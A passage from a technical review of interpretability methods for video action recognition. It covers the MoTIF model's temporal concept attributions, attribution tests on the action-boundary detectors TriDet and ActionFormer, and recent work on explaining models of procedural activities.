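where τ is a constant. Each window's importance is its share of the sum:

πₜ = exp(sₜ / τ) / Σᵤ exp(sᵤ / τ)

With τ = 1 and scores of 1, 2 and 4, the three windows have importances of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. Within each window, a concept contributes its value times its weight for the class. The explanation can therefore show which concepts mattered and when.

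In one film clip, a man eats an apple and then throws it away. The correct label was "throw", but MoTIF predicted "eat". In the explanation, the concept "eat" contributed most, and its attention was concentrated on the early windows, where the apple was clearly visible. This suggests why the model went wrong, although an attention map alone cannot prove the cause.

Removing windows gives more direct evidence. When the researchers set all concepts to zero in the four most important windows, 27% of predictions on Breakfast changed, compared with 4% for four random windows, so the timing in the explanations has some value. Setting the four most important concepts to zero throughout the video had a much larger effect, changing 97% of predictions. The comparison is uneven, though, because four windows are only a small part of a typical Breakfast video.

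MoTIF can use order when a task requires it. On the artificial sequences, shuffling reduced its accuracy from 87.0% to 21.1%, which is close to chance. On Breakfast, shuffling the windows reduced accuracy only from 87.3% to between 85.2% and 86.6%, so even in these recipe videos the model could usually recognise the activity without the original order. On Something-Something V2, accuracy fell from 30.0% to about 27%, so the model used order somewhat more than on Breakfast, but its accuracy was low even without shuffling.

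The formula for F does not depend on the order of the windows, so order can affect the prediction only through the earlier attention step, which includes each window's position. In the main version of MoTIF, that step links a concept only to itself. It can connect "egg" in one window with "egg" in another, but it cannot directly connect "whisk" in one with "pan" in the next. The maps can show when each concept contributed, but not that the model compared the times of two different concepts.

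Allowing concepts to interact freely raised accuracy on Something-Something V2 by up to 10.1 percentage points but made it harder to tell what each concept contributed. Window length is also an open choice. Knab and colleagues used 32 frames for Breakfast and 8 or 16 for their other datasets, and they suggest that future models could adapt the length to the action.

### Explaining where an action starts and ends

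A natural way to find events is to run a detector that predicts when each action starts and ends. *What Places an Action Boundary?* (Lan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines what determines those predictions in two detectors, TriDet and ActionFormer. TriDet has convolutional prediction layers and a branch that averages over the whole video, while ActionFormer is a transformer whose attention covers only nearby time steps.

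Both detectors take features computed by another network as input, rather than the frames themselves. The input was a series of I3D features, each computed from 16 frames, for the sports videos in THUMOS14, and SlowFast features, each computed from 32 frames, for the kitchen videos in EPIC-KITCHENS-100. The explanations therefore show which short clips mattered, but not which frames within them. Tracing the evidence further back would require explaining I3D or SlowFast as well.

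The method follows the same principle as Shapley values. It replaces every feature with an average one, restores the real features in 32 random orders, and averages how much each restoration changes the class score, the start time or the end time. Like ordinary Shapley values, the results do not show whether the order of events mattered.

For start and end times, a positive attribution means that a feature moved the boundary later, and a negative one means earlier. Lan and colleagues checked the attributions by removing blocks of neighbouring features and measuring how far the boundary moved. For TriDet on the kitchen videos, the correlation between attribution and movement was 0.17 when they restored features one by one in any order. Keeping groups of neighbouring features together raised the correlation to 0.22, and adding a comparison that removed only the content just inside the boundary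 raised it to 0.34, which is still modest.

They replaced a stretch just inside an action's boundary, about a sixth of the action's length, with features from another video. This typically lowered the class score and shortened the detected action. Their main finding is that replacements that weakened recognition more, by lowering the class score further, did not move the boundary further. Across boundaries, the correlation between the drop in score and the boundary's movement ranged from −0.30 to 0.08, depending on the detector, the features and the dataset.

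Explanations of the class score had the same limitation. They predicted changes in that score fairly well, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.75, but their correlations with the boundary's movement were only −0.27 to 0.07. Explanations of the boundaries themselves correlated with that movement at 0.21 to 0.53. A frame attribution for "frying an egg" is therefore a poor guide to when the frying starts, and using it to divide a video into events could put the boundaries in the wrong place.

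A detector's design can also limit how far an explanation can reach. For the 18 ActionFormer detections checked per dataset, replacing everything outside a fixed distance from the detection left the output unchanged, so more distant actions cannot be part of the explanation for those detections. TriDet has no such limit because its averaging branch covers the whole video. Lan and colleagues examined only well-placed detections and explained one action at a time, so their results do not show how a model uses a series of actions.

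### Recent work on procedures

Very little work from 2025 and 2026 explains how recurrent or 3D convolutional models classify procedures. Trędowicz and colleagues tested READ on instructional videos, but they did not change the order of the steps. Most other recent work on long procedures is about recognising them better or finding mistakes in them.

Some of these systems would be suitable for explanation. *Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities* (2025) describes one that computes features with a 3D network such as I3D, then uses a separate temporal model to mark mistakes in each frame. One could swap two steps in its input and check whether the mistake score changes at the right moment. *P-JEPA* (2026) trains a model on recordings longer than 30 minutes, using features from I3D and other encoders. It also warns that a model that accepts long inputs does not necessarily reason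 about time.

*InstrAct* (2026) directly tests whether models recognize the order of actions, using 2,000 instructional videos. A model has to choose the correct description from a list in which the others contain the same actions in a different order, so recognizing the actions alone is not enough. However, a wrong answer could come from misreading either the text or the video, and the test does not show which frames led to the answer.

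Frame attribution alone also cannot explain why a model predicts a step that the person skipped. *ESTANet* (2026) finds errors in procedures using two detectors, one with a short temporal range and one with a long range. In an example with a missing step, the short-range detector followed the actions on screen, while the long-range detector predicted the skipped step. No frame showed that step, so the evidence for it must have come from the surrounding actions or from the usual procedure in the training videos. Removing the earlier actions one at a time would show which of them led to the prediction.
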